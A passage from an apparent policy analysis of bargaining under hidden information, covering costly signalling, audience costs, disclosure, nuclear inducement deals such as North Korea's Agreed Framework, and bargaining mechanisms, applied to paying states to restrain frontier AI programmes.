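Real signals often combine sunk costs with tied hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that a mobilised army costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning, which makes a threat to fight more believable. Bluffing then becomes possible again. In his later numerical example, mobilising also makes war 10 worse for the defender. A tough defender that would have resisted now gives way, because it expects to lose 11 or 15 by fighting and only 10 by yielding. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on mobilisation,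 argues that military spending can be a better signal than tied hands because it also leaves the state stronger if deterrence fails.

A challenger gains that advantage only if it mobilises enough. If it underestimates the defender, it may mobilise enough to commit itself to fighting but too little to make the defender give way. Both sides can also commit themselves to fighting. Fearon thinks this happened in 1914, when leaders believed that striking first brought a large advantage. The range of settlements that both sides would honour was already narrow, so relatively few costly signals were enough to commit Germany, Austria and Russia to war.

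### Do voters punish empty threats?

Audience costs matter to this argument only if they exist and foreign governments notice them. The political scientist Michael Tomz produced the first direct evidence of these costs in 2007, using experiments inside opinion surveys. Respondents disapproved more of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start, and the disapproval grew with the level of escalation. It was especially clear among politically active people, who have the most influence on policy.

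A penalty for backing down commits a leader only if it is larger than the penalty for going to war. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, notes that Tomz did not compare the two. The paper uses two large survey experiments to measure presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. This is the right test because a president who would lose 10 points of approval by backing down and 20 by fighting still has good reason to back down.

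Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises found very little evidence of them. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs appeared only where voters were already hawkish and had often pressed for the threat themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether they were angry about the broken promise or the retreat. In a 2012 article on a dozen great-power crises, the historian Marc Trachtenberg reported little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

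Snyder and Borghard also doubt that leaders want to tie their hands. They cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no threat that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders usually kept their warnings vague. The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression at places and by means of its own choosing, so voters had nothing definite to hold it to. Authoritarian governments, the usual targets of democratic threats, also may not believe that an election can bind a president.

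Defenders of the theory reply that historians are looking at a biased sample. As Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* puts it, the more a leader expects to suffer for an empty threat, the less likely the leader is to make one. If audience costs worked perfectly, no leader would ever incur them. Snyder and Borghard knew this, so they looked for signs that leaders anticipated the costs. The reply explains why punishments are rare, but not why clear threats are. Leaders may be vague because they fear the voters, in which case the costs are real but governments are avoiding them rather than using them as a signal.

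Other experiments test whether observers believe a threat more when it is costly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) surveyed 1,707 American adults about two countries, X and Z, in a territorial dispute. X threatens war, and each respondent learns that the threat has a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. The study tested sunk costs, tied hands and two other kinds of cost. Instalment costs are paid in the future whatever happens, like the expense of running a military base abroad. Reducible costs are paid in advance, but the state recovers them if it carries out the threat. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters has already paid part of the cost of a war. The table gives the average rating of how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

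| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs both made the threat more credible. Low costs of either kind did no better than none, perhaps because observers infer that the sender could not bear a higher one. Reducible costs made the threat more credible whether they were high or low. Instalment costs had a weak effect, and the difference between a high instalment cost and none could easily be due to chance.

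Comparing the rows is risky because the wording of the questions evidently affected the ratings a good deal. The threat is costless in every cell of the first column, yet the ratings there range from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than a high tied-hands cost produced.

Survey answers may also differ from behaviour. In an earlier experiment by Quek, participants played a game for real incentives. Those with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but sinking costs did not change how likely their opponents were to give way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), found that people read the same signal differently. So a costly signal probably has some effect, but a state that sends one cannot count on its rival drawing the intended conclusion.

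### When silence gives the secret away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a party that can prove its private information may be unable to keep it secret. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can stay silent about it, but cannot pass off false evidence as true.

Suppose a candidate state's chance of building a frontier system is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and a payer will give it $1 billion for each percentage point in the payer's estimate of that chance. The candidate can prove its chance by opening its programme to inspectors, and loses nothing by doing so. If every candidate stayed silent, the payer would assume the average and pay $50 billion. Candidates with a chance above 50 per cent would then do better by letting the inspectors in. The payer would realise that those still silent were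 all below 50 per cent, and pay them $25 billion. Now everyone above 25 per cent would want to prove it, and so on down, in a process economists call unravelling. In the end only a candidate with no chance has nothing to gain from inspection, so the payer treats silence as a sign of weakness.

The unravelling stops partway if proof is expensive. Suppose inspection costs the candidate 10 and all candidates below some level t stay silent. The payer then gives the silent candidates the average, t/2. A candidate at t would get t − 10 by proving its chance, so it is indifferent between proof and silence when t − 10 = t/2, or t = 20. Candidates below 20 per cent stay silent. If inspection costs 30, those below 60 per cent stay silent, and if it costs 50 or more, nobody proves anything.

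The argument also works only if the payer knows that the candidate has proof to give, since otherwise a silent candidate might have no evidence. It applies better to capability than to resolve, because inspectors can count chips but cannot measure how much a government wants to use them.

### Japan's secret in 1904

Proving a capability can destroy the advantage it reveals, as disclosing Japan's war plan in 1904 could have done. Russia could not judge Japan's strength from its silence about the plan, since a weak Japan would have kept quiet too. The Tsar and his advisers were not eager for a war in Asia, which they saw as a drain on forces needed elsewhere, but they thought Japan would not dare to attack. Britain, Japan's new ally, had a better idea than Russia did of how good the Japanese army was. As Japan decided on war, its navy asked for a two-week delay to even the odds at sea.

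A hypothetical example shows why a country in Japan's position might prefer war to proving its strength. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 15. Russia thinks Japan has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 90 − 15 = 75 from a war and will concede at most 25. With surprise on its side, Japan actually has a 50 per cent chance, so it expects 50 − 15 = 35 from a war. That is more than Russia will concede, so no deal is possible.

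If Japan reveals its plan, Russia believes it but also prepares for it, which cuts Japan's chance of winning to 30 per cent. War is then worth 15 to Japan and 55 to Russia, so both would do better with any deal that gives Japan between 15 and 45. The midpoint is 30, which is less than the 35 Japan expects from a surprise attack, so Japan keeps its secret and fights. If Russia could have learned Japan's true strength without learning how to counter it, an even split would have given each side 50, compared with 35 from war.

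### Pretending to be weak

A strong state may do more than stay silent about its strength and act as if it were weak. In late 1950, as United Nations forces advanced through North Korea, China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country. They marched by mountain roads and hid during the day, and officers could shoot any man who moved when aircraft were overhead. American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese troops, with more than 440,000 on their own side. On 24 November, General MacArthur launched an offensive to finish the war by Christmas, and the Chinese defeated it.

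This is puzzling if China wanted to deter the advance, since a visible army might have done so. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* explains this with a model in which a state wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if fighting starts. A challenger, which may be strong or weak, makes a demand, and the defender accepts or refuses. A defender that refuses can pay to arm before the war, but arming is worth the money only against a strong challenger.

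In an example that fits his model, the prize is worth 100, each side loses 5 if they fight, and the defender loses another 10 if it arms. A strong challenger wins 90 per cent of the time against an unprepared defender and 60 per cent against a prepared one. A weak challenger's chances are 10 and 5 per cent.

A strong challenger can demand 75. No weak challenger would demand that much, so the defender knows it faces a strong one. The defender refuses 85 per cent of the time and arms whenever it refuses. War against an armed defender is worth 55 to the challenger, which therefore expects (0.85 × 55) + (0.15 × 75) = 58. The strong challenger can instead demand 31, as a weak one would. The defender then refuses half the time and goes to war unprepared. That war is worth 85 to the challenger, which again expects (0.5 × 85) + (0.5 × 31) = 58. If the two types are equally common, strong challengers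 choose the modest demand one time in four. They choose it for the chance to fight an unprepared defender, since a certain 31 would be a poor deal for them.

In Slantchev's model, feints become rarer as surprise becomes more valuable, because a defender with more to lose from being caught unprepared arms on weaker suspicions. He also qualifies the Korean case, saying that by November China may have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support, which would have left it little reason to reveal its army.

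In the model, a state that has not mobilised may be weak or may be hiding its strength, so less can be inferred from the absence of a signal. The model also gives a reason to doubt the claim that democracies bargain better because their public debates reveal their resolve, since an opponent can learn from the same debates when to arm. In paid restraint, a candidate that fears sabotage has a similar reason to make its AI programme look weak, even though this would lower the price it could ask for stopping.

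Even a purely verbal threat can be somewhat credible if the state making it fears how its opponent will react. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models states that know a threat will change how others see their intentions. Only a sufficiently resolved state would accept the consequences of making such a threat, so the threat can reveal resolve. But some resolved states will keep quiet to avoid those consequences, and war can follow because their opponents never learned how resolved they were.

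### Refusing a good deal for the sake of the next one

A party that expects many later bargains has a reason to turn down an offer it likes. Suppose a candidate state's reservation price is 20 and a payer offers 45 for a year of restraint. If the candidate accepts, payers will conclude that it will settle for little and offer 30 in each later year. If it refuses, they will offer 50. With one later year, accepting gains it 25 + 10 = 35 over its reservation price and refusing gains it 30, so it accepts. With two later years, accepting gains it 45 and refusing gains it 60, so it turns down a deal that both sides would have preferred to none, because refusing raises later offers.

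A careful payer would know that candidates with low prices have this motive, and would raise its later offers by less. It would still raise them somewhat if candidates with high prices refused more often than those with low prices. The payer also has a reputation to protect. If it gives one country a generous sum, other countries will ask for the same, so it may refuse a price that would be worth paying if nobody else heard of it.

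Fearon uses the same reasoning to explain some wars as costly signals. Some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to show that the United States would fight for distant interests. Small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought much larger powers they could not expect to defeat, which may have taught others that these nations were hard to subdue. A rising power may also pick a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise.

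Reputation can also make talk more honest. The political scientist Anne Sartori, whose work Trager summarises, argues that a state that needs others to believe its future threats has reason not to risk its credibility on a bluff. Fearon allows that this could overturn his result about cheap talk if states meet often enough in similar enough disputes. For paid restraint, a candidate would have to negotiate many times, and the payer would have to find out afterwards whether the candidate's earlier claims were true. If a government bluffs about a programme and then accepts money to stop it, the bluff may never be discovered, because nobody will see what the programme would have produced.

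## Nuclear bargains with states that might not have built

Governments have paid other governments not to build a dangerous technology, often without knowing whether they would have built it. In 1994, for example, the United States promised North Korea oil and two nuclear reactors in return for a freeze on its weapons programme. Nuclear bargains like this are the closest well-studied precedent for paid restraint in frontier AI. Researchers have modelled them and searched the historical record to see which countries were paid, and when.

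### Two kinds of aspirant

*A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) describes a strong state, the payer, that wants to keep a weaker state, the aspirant, from having nuclear weapons. A motivated aspirant values the weapons, whether for security, prestige or domestic politics, and would harm the payer by keeping them. A normal aspirant gains nothing from having them in peacetime and would not threaten anyone. Only the aspirant knows which type it is.

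The aspirant first decides whether to build weapons. Building costs money but always succeeds. The payer, which sees neither the aspirant's type nor its decision, then attacks or offers a sum, possibly zero, in return for verified disarmament. If the payer attacks, it wins, but with greater losses if the aspirant has weapons. An aspirant that refuses an offer keeps whatever it has built.

The table lists the model's main quantities with example values. The value of m and the two costs of attack come from Benson and Wen's appendix, with the costs multiplied by 100. The other values are invented.

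| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Probability that the aspirant is motivated | 0.5 |
| d | Value of the weapons to a motivated aspirant, and so the lowest price at which it would give them up | 20 |
| w | Harm to the payer if a motivated aspirant keeps its weapons | 60 |
| k | Cost of building | 12 |
| g | Value of the weapons to either type if the payer attacks | 48 |
| c_armed | Payer's cost of attacking an aspirant with weapons | 30 |
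| c_unarmed | Payer's cost of attacking an aspirant without them | 10 |

### Why predictable behaviour earns nothing

If the payer were certain to offer 20, an aspirant without weapons would collect the money too, because the payer can't tell the difference. Neither type would then spend 12 on building. The payer would foresee this and offer nothing, since an unarmed aspirant has nothing to give up. But if it offers nothing, a motivated aspirant will build, because weapons worth 20 cost only 12. The payer then faces an even chance of losing 60, so it would again prefer to pay 20.

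Benson and Wen prove that the payer never makes a positive offer when both sides behave predictably. Only three predictable outcomes are stable. If the weapons cost more to build than they are worth even to a motivated aspirant, nobody builds. If they are worth building but don't worry the payer much, a motivated aspirant builds and the payer tolerates it. In the third outcome, both normal and motivated aspirants build and the payer attacks. A normal aspirant builds only because it expects an attack and would rather fight with the weapons than without them. The payer attacks because it expects to find weapons and thinks the aspirant is quite likely to be motivated.

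Payments become possible when neither side can predict exactly what the other will do. Game theorists model this with mixed strategies, in which each side chooses among its options with certain probabilities. Benson and Wen interpret an aspirant's mixed strategy as an ambiguous programme, one that may or may not have produced weapons. Their Proposition 4 gives the conditions under which ambiguity can bring a payment:

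c_unarmed ≤ d ≤ c_armed, and d ≤ m × w

If these conditions hold, there is a stable outcome in which the payer attacks with probability k/g and otherwise offers d. The overall probability that the aspirant has built is (d − c_unarmed) / (c_armed − c_unarmed), and a motivated aspirant builds with probability at least d / (m × w).

With the values in the table, the payer attacks a quarter of the time and otherwise offers 20. The aspirant builds half the time overall. A motivated aspirant must build at least two-thirds of the time; for example, it might build 75 per cent of the time and a normal one 25 per cent.

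Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. An attack costs the payer 10 or 30 with equal probability, an average of 20, the same as the payment. Doing nothing would cost it 0.5 × 0.75 × 60 = 22.5. For a normal aspirant, weapons worth 48 in a war are worth 12 when the chance of war is one in four, which is what they cost.

This is pooling, because both types sometimes build and both accept the same offer. A normal aspirant would have given up its weapons for nothing, so the whole payment of 20 is an information rent. But it also runs a one-in-four risk of war. If it would lose b in a war, its expected payoff is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × b, which is positive only if b is below 60. When b is above 60, it would be better off if the payer knew it was harmless.

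### When the risk is worth the price

If the payer does nothing, it suffers only if the aspirant is motivated and has built. Its expected loss is then at most m × w, where m is the probability that the aspirant is motivated and w is the harm a motivated aspirant would do by building. To persuade a motivated aspirant, the payer must offer at least d. A normal aspirant will take that offer too, so the payer spends d whichever type it faces. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if m × w is at least d.

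The table varies the probability and the harm, and keeps the price at 20.

| Probability that the aspirant is motivated | Harm if it keeps its weapons | Probability × harm | What the payer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | Offers 20 or attacks |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | Lets it build |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | Lets it build |
| 20% | 120 | 24 | Offers 20 or attacks |

When the probability is 50 per cent and the harm to the payer is 30, a motivated aspirant ends up with weapons worth 20 to it. Both would have preferred a payment of 25 for restraint. But the payer can't make that offer to motivated aspirants alone, and if it paid both types, it would spend 50 on average for every 30 of harm it prevented. Hidden information therefore leads the payer to offer nothing, whereas in Fearon's war game it leads the side making the demand to ask for too much.

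More harmless aspirants can also end payments. If the harm is 60, the payer will pay when half of all aspirants are motivated but not when only a fifth are. So if many normal countries look like motivated ones, the payer may stop paying anyone, and the few countries it most needed to stop will build.

The other conditions in Proposition 4 compare the price with the cost of an attack. If a motivated aspirant wanted more than 30, the payer would rather attack, even if it was sure of finding weapons. If the price were below 10, the payer would rather pay than attack even an unarmed aspirant.

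*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen 2012) adds an outcome in which the payer never attacks because attacking would be worse for it than paying. Without the threat of attack, a normal aspirant in the original example has no war to prepare for, so it never builds. A motivated one builds two-thirds of the time, and the payer offers 20 only 40 per cent of the time. A normal aspirant can expect 0.4 × 20 = 8 without building or bluffing, because the payer does not know its type. The payer still has a one-in-five chance of facing an armed, motivated aspirant. Paid restraint would probably look more like this than like the version with attacks.

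Benson and Wen use the model to explain why the United States offered inducements to some states seeking nuclear weapons and not others. In the early 1990s, it offered them to North Korea but apparently not to India. American intelligence thought that India had enough material for 20 to 25 weapons and could assemble several within days. India wanted the weapons badly, for protection against China and Pakistan and for its international standing, so it would have demanded a lot to give them up. An Indian bomb also worried Washington much less than a North Korean one, so the United States settled for pressing India not to test.

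The payer's estimate of the harm can also change. President Kennedy at first called the prospect of a Chinese bomb intolerable, and his administration explored striking China's programme jointly with the Soviet Union. Officials later decided that a Chinese bomb would be a setback the United States could tolerate, and that an attack would not be worth the consequences. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

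These cases fit the model but are a weak test of it, for the same reason as Fearon's war game. Nobody measured how much India or North Korea valued the bomb before seeing how each behaved. The sharp division into two types is also a convenient simplification, since most real governments probably have some interest in the bomb and would do some harm with it.

### What inspections change

Benson and Wen suggested, based on their 2010 model, that an aspirant can profit from keeping its programme ambiguous. In 2012 they checked this by comparing the model with a second game, in which inspectors can see whether the aspirant has built but not whether it is motivated. The comparison did not support their suggestion, because the aspirant is always paid under inspections wherever it would sometimes be paid under ambiguity.

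In the original example, both types now build openly, and the payer offers 20 every time because it would lose 30 by attacking an armed aspirant and an average of 30 by doing nothing. The payer can now make a predictable offer because an aspirant that hasn't built can no longer collect it. But a normal aspirant, which would not otherwise have built, will spend 12 on weapons it doesn't want so that it can sell them for 20. Inspectors can see that it has armed, but not why.

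Inspections also make possible some payments that secrecy rules out. When an aspirant has a 50 per cent chance of being motivated and the harm is 30, a payer that cannot see who has built never pays. With inspections, a motivated aspirant always builds, a normal one builds half the time, and the payer buys out 60 per cent of the aspirants it sees building. Two-thirds of those aspirants are motivated, so the expected harm from each is 20, the same as the price. Building is a partly informative costly signal because its cost of 12 deters some normal aspirants.

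Benson and Wen connect this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement under which most countries forswear nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. About 190 countries have joined. In 2010, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, spent $114 million on 890 civilian technology projects, or about $130,000 each. Much of this money presumably went to countries that would never have built a bomb. A payer can afford to give this much without knowing which countries are motivated to build one, but it could not afford to give every country two reactors and a supply of oil.

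### When the payments come

In both of these games, an aspirant either has weapons or doesn't. Real programmes take years. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe work out when in those years the two sides can strike a deal. They find that a deal is possible only if not having one would lead to costly conflict.

In their theory, deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success, but not in between. The payer can enforce an early deal only by threatening sanctions, but it can enforce a late one by threatening immediate conflict. Even so, a late deal must be more generous to the state. A state that expects the payer to offer a late deal will refuse an early one and continue its programme.

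Suppose the payer offers a state 10 at the start of its programme. The state thinks it has an even chance of getting far enough to be paid 40 to stop later, and the extra work would cost 6. Carrying on is worth 0.5 × 40 − 6 = 14, so the state refuses 10. The payer could offer 15, which is less than the 20 it would otherwise expect to pay later. But if the early deal is enforced only by sanctions, the state might take the 15 and keep working in secret. The payer would do better if it could convince everyone that it would never make a late offer, but once a programme is near success, the payer has a strong reason to make one.

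Bas and Coe tested these predictions against past deals over nuclear programmes and found support for them. Any such test has a small sample, because only a few dozen countries have ever built the facilities needed to make material for a bomb.

The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015) that a state's leverage peaks when it first becomes able to enrich uranium or reprocess reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. A state needs one or the other to make material for a bomb, and both are hard to master.

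Before this step, the threat is weak and the programme is easy to stop. In 1975, South Korea tried to gain leverage from little more than contracts with France for a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The United States threatened to reconsider the entire security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the French contract.

Well after this step, a state can convincingly threaten to build a bomb, but its promise to stop is weak. If it could produce a bomb's worth of material quickly, it has to accept deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections before anyone will believe it has given up. Domestic politics also make the programme harder to trade away, because by then the state has paid for the plant, trained the scientists and created a group of officials and officers who want results.

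Volpe sorts the main episodes by how severe the threat was and how strongly the state bound itself to restraint.

| | Strong promise of restraint | Weak promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat: the state has recently gained enrichment or reprocessing | Successful bargain: Italy in the 1960s, West Germany 1969, Japan 1972, North Korea 1994, Libya 2003 | Deadlock: Japan 1964, North Korea 1993, Iran 2005 |
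| Severe threat: the state could soon have enough material for a bomb | Bargain at a high cost to the state: Iran 2013 | Sanctions and containment: North Korea 2006, Iran 2009 |

Japan comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it made the same kind of demand at several stages, asking the United States to return Okinawa and other Pacific islands. Its attempt to use its nuclear potential as leverage in 1957 failed because it had hardly any nuclear technology. Its leaders tried again from 1964, as its reactors and reprocessing plans took shape, and five years of detailed talks produced a deal in which Japan got Okinawa back and committed to staying non-nuclear. The United States may have had other reasons to return territory to an important ally, so the nuclear promise may not have been decisive.

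Italy looks most like a normal type that received concessions. Volpe quotes the historian Leopoldo Nuti's conclusion that Italian diplomats stirred up the issue of atomic weapons but "did not really intend to go nuclear". They expected diplomatic benefits from being on the nuclear threshold and used that position to press the United States to accept European requests.

American officials noticed the pattern at the time. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, describes a 1975 intelligence assessment of several allies that had tried to win concessions by raising the prospect of acquiring nuclear weapons. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted military help and firmer defence commitments, and Japan wanted Okinawa. The CIA predicted that more states would exploit their threshold positions "as much or more than their actual capabilities". Volpe lists Pakistan, North Korea,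 Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia among the states that later did.

Volpe's finding seems to conflict with Bas and Coe's, since he thinks leverage falls as a programme advances and they think late deals are more generous. Some of the difference may be a matter of definition, because a state that has just mastered enrichment has already done much of the hardest work and may count as late in Bas and Coe's theory. They also disagree about what makes a late deal credible. Bas and Coe think the payer's threat of immediate conflict makes the state keep its promise, while Volpe thinks the state has to make its own promise believable, which gets harder as the programme grows. Iran's interim deal of 2013 partly supports both views. Iran's programme was already advanced when it got the deal, but the deal came only after years of sanctions, and Volpe judges the rewards modest for what Iran had to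 give up.

His table is weaker evidence than it looks. Rating the strength of a promise is partly subjective, and a scholar who knows that a deal followed may lean towards calling the promise strong. Several entries also come from the same dispute at different dates, so they are not independent tests.

### North Korea

North Korea is a hard case for all these theories, because the United States paid it not to build nuclear weapons and it eventually built them anyway.

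North Korea had practice in getting concessions from larger powers. During the Cold War, it played its two patrons, the Soviet Union and China, against each other. Moscow refused a request for free military aid in 1962 but agreed to a larger one a few years later, after its split with Beijing. In 1985, North Korea signed the NPT in exchange for a Soviet nuclear power plant, but it resisted inspections until 1992. To get it to accept them, the United States offered to withdraw its tactical nuclear weapons from South Korea, suspend that year's joint military exercise and hold a one-time diplomatic meeting in New York.

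After the Soviet Union collapsed, North Korea needed a new source of fuel. It also had a large reprocessing plant at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. IAEA inspectors found inconsistencies in its programme and in 1993 demanded special inspections. North Korea threatened to leave the NPT, but indicated that it would forgo the bomb in return for economic and political concessions. President Clinton considered air strikes on Yongbyon. His officials estimated that the resulting war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops and cost $61 billion.

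The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in 1994. The United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against North Korea, to improve relations, and to provide oil and two light-water reactors. North Korea agreed to freeze its weapons programme and admit inspectors. In their 2010 paper, Benson and Wen treat this as a clear case of a state using ambiguity to obtain payment, because an attack was expensive, the United States was worried and the price seemed affordable. Volpe argues that North Korea had reached the best point for a bargain, because it could threaten to make plutonium but did not yet have much of it. North Korea also needed fuel, so the United States could punish it by stopping the oil.

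A few years later, North Korea tried to sell its ballistic missile programme in the same way and failed. The Framework collapsed in 2002, when it emerged that North Korea had been pursuing uranium enrichment, in violation of its promise. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the NPT and restarted its plutonium programme. On 19 September 2005, during a new round of talks, it agreed to give up its entire nuclear programme. The next day, it said it would not do so until it got light-water reactors. In October 2006, it tested a nuclear device.

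Many people conclude that North Korea always wanted the bomb and that it bargained to collect benefits and avoid an attack while it worked. Several former American officials told Volpe that it had tried to get both the benefits and the bomb. Victor Cha, deputy head of the American delegation to the later talks, came to believe that North Korea would negotiate over the size of its programme but not over its status as a nuclear power. In 2012, two years after using North Korea as an example of a state worth paying, Benson and Wen suggested that it might be a motivated type that wanted the weapons for status, and that a more aggressive policy might have worked better than payment. Their model is consistent with either interpretation because nobody outside North Korea knows the value of d.

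Volpe's own explanation combines the two motives. The regime needed foreign concessions to keep its military and political elite loyal, and the freeze also gave it time to work on missiles and enrichment. He adds that influential members of the elite may have gained a growing stake in the nuclear programme, so North Korea could have been willing to sell in 1994 and unwilling by 2007. That year, after the test, the United States offered rewards for dismantling the programme in stages. North Korea took some of the first steps and then stopped.

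North Korea's signature in 1994 doesn't reveal what it intended, because a state ready to give up the bomb, a state playing for time and an undecided state would all have accepted oil in return for a freeze. The secret enrichment work makes it hard to see North Korea as a harmless state that was only bluffing, but a government that feared losing its oil might also have wanted a fallback. The 2006 test doesn't show what North Korea would have accepted twelve years earlier.

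The Framework also failed in a way that Benson and Wen's model leaves out. In the model, an aspirant that accepts an offer disarms, and the payer can verify it. The Framework froze the plutonium route, but North Korea pursued enrichment out of the inspectors' sight. Whether a state keeps such a bargain as its power grows is a commitment problem. The payment may still have been worthwhile if North Korea always wanted the bomb, because the plutonium programme stayed frozen for about eight years.

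### Bluffs that leave no trace

Volpe counts a country only if it had mastered enrichment or reprocessing and explicitly linked its restraint to a demand. His list of representative cases has seven countries. He leaves out Iraq, which could make small amounts of weapons-usable material by 1987 but never used its programme to bargain. He also leaves out Argentina and Brazil, whose governments made no threats tied to their programmes.

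These are sensible rules for studying how such bargaining works, but they make it hard to say how often a bluff succeeds. Suppose ten countries that would not build a bomb hint that they might. The payer ignores eight of them, which then drop the subject, and pays the other two. If only the two payments leave much of a record, a historian will find two successful bluffs and may conclude that bluffing nearly always works, when it worked one time in five.

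Successful bluffs are hard to identify too, because a normal aspirant that accepts a reward looks just like a motivated one. Governments also have reasons to keep these bargains quiet. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, linked the nuclear question to Okinawa only in private to avoid damaging the alliance, and a government rewarded for giving up nothing would be unlikely to publicize it. Historians can sometimes work out what a government intended, as Nuti did for Italy, but usually only decades later.

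Countries that could have bluffed but didn't are the hardest to observe. Research on sanctions has the same problem. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) finds that, since the late 1970s, sanctions have not stopped nuclear weapons programmes that were already under way. It argues that the policy has still succeeded by deterring other countries from starting programmes, an effect that is missed by looking only at existing ones. Payments could have the opposite hidden effect. A government that saw North Korea get a deal for oil and reactors may have kept a doubtful programme going in the hope of a similar offer, and a list of completed deals would not include it.

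## Whether a better negotiating procedure can remove the problem

In most of the negotiations described so far, one side proposes terms and the other accepts or rejects them. Real governments haggle, adjourn, send envoys and call in mediators. Perhaps the negotiations fail because the procedure is crude, and a better one would let the same governments agree without revealing their secrets.

There is some reason to think a better procedure could remove the problem. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, note that one standard model has a trade-off between better terms and a higher risk of war, which small changes to the timing of offers can remove. They also point out that a crisis, unlike an election, has no natural set of rules. Either side might propose terms, walk out or bring in a third party, so there are too many possible procedures to examine one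 by one.

### Testing every procedure at once

Economists get around this with the revelation principle. Suppose two governments are about to negotiate under some procedure, however complicated, and each has a plan for what it will do at every turn, depending on its reservation price. Each gives a trusted clerk its plan and, in confidence, its price, and the clerk plays out the talks on paper. The result is the same as if the governments had met. Neither gains by giving the clerk a false price, because the clerk would then follow the plan for that price, which the government could have done itself in the real talks. Myerson and Satterthwaite make this argument in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983).

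So if any procedure can produce a result, honest reports to a clerk can produce it too. This is useful even if nobody employs a clerk, because a theorist who shows that no clerk could produce a certain result while making honesty worthwhile has also shown that no haggling or arbitration could produce it.

A candidate state will still report its price honestly only if doing so leaves it no worse off than lying. Suppose a payer offers every candidate 50. A clerk could get the same result by asking each candidate for the lowest payment it would accept and arranging a deal at 50 whenever the answer is 50 or less. A candidate that would accept 10 can safely say so, but only because the clerk never uses the answer to pay it less.

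### When a deal may not be worth making

Myerson and Satterthwaite applied the principle to a single buyer and a seller with one item. In paid restraint, the candidate sells restraint and the payer buys it. Each side knows only its own value. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a range. The ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worth making. Knowing its own value, each side takes part only if it expects not to lose by doing so. No outsider adds money, and both sides are risk-neutral. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that under these conditions no procedure can always produce a deal when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's and no deal otherwise.

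One procedure makes both sides honest, but it needs outside money. It charges the payer the lowest price the candidate says it would accept, and pays the candidate what the payer says restraint is worth, so neither can improve its own price by lying. If restraint is worth 0.7 to the payer and the candidate would accept 0.4, the payer pays 0.4, the candidate receives 0.7, and a third party must supply the other 0.3. When both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this subsidy averages 1/6 per negotiation, counting those that end without a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure can secure every mutually beneficial deal with a smaller average subsidy.

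Without that subsidy, the best the two sides can do in this case is surprisingly simple. Each writes down a price. If the payer's bid is at least as high as the candidate's asking price, they deal at the midpoint, and otherwise they go home. Both sides shade their figures. With v_c as the candidate's true price and v_p as the payer's true value, there is an equilibrium in which

asking price = (2/3)v_c + 1/4

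bid = (2/3)v_p + 1/12

A candidate with a price of 0.3 asks for 0.45, a payer with a value of 0.7 bids 0.55, and they settle at 0.5. If the candidate's price is 0.5 instead, it asks for 0.58, which is more than the same payer bids, so they miss a deal worth 0.2 to them jointly. In general, they agree only when the payer's value exceeds the candidate's price by at least 1/4.

That happens in 9/32 of cases, or 28 per cent, although a deal would be worthwhile in half of all cases. The lost deals would all have produced small gains, so the two sides still realise about 84 per cent of the possible gains. The table compares this procedure with others, again with both values spread evenly from 0 to 1.

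| Procedure | Cases that end in a deal | Share of possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is hidden | 50% | 100% |
| Split the difference | 28% | 84% |
| The payer makes one final offer | 25% | 75% |
| Both accept or refuse a fixed price of 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| A broker arranges deals for its own profit | 12.5% | 50% |

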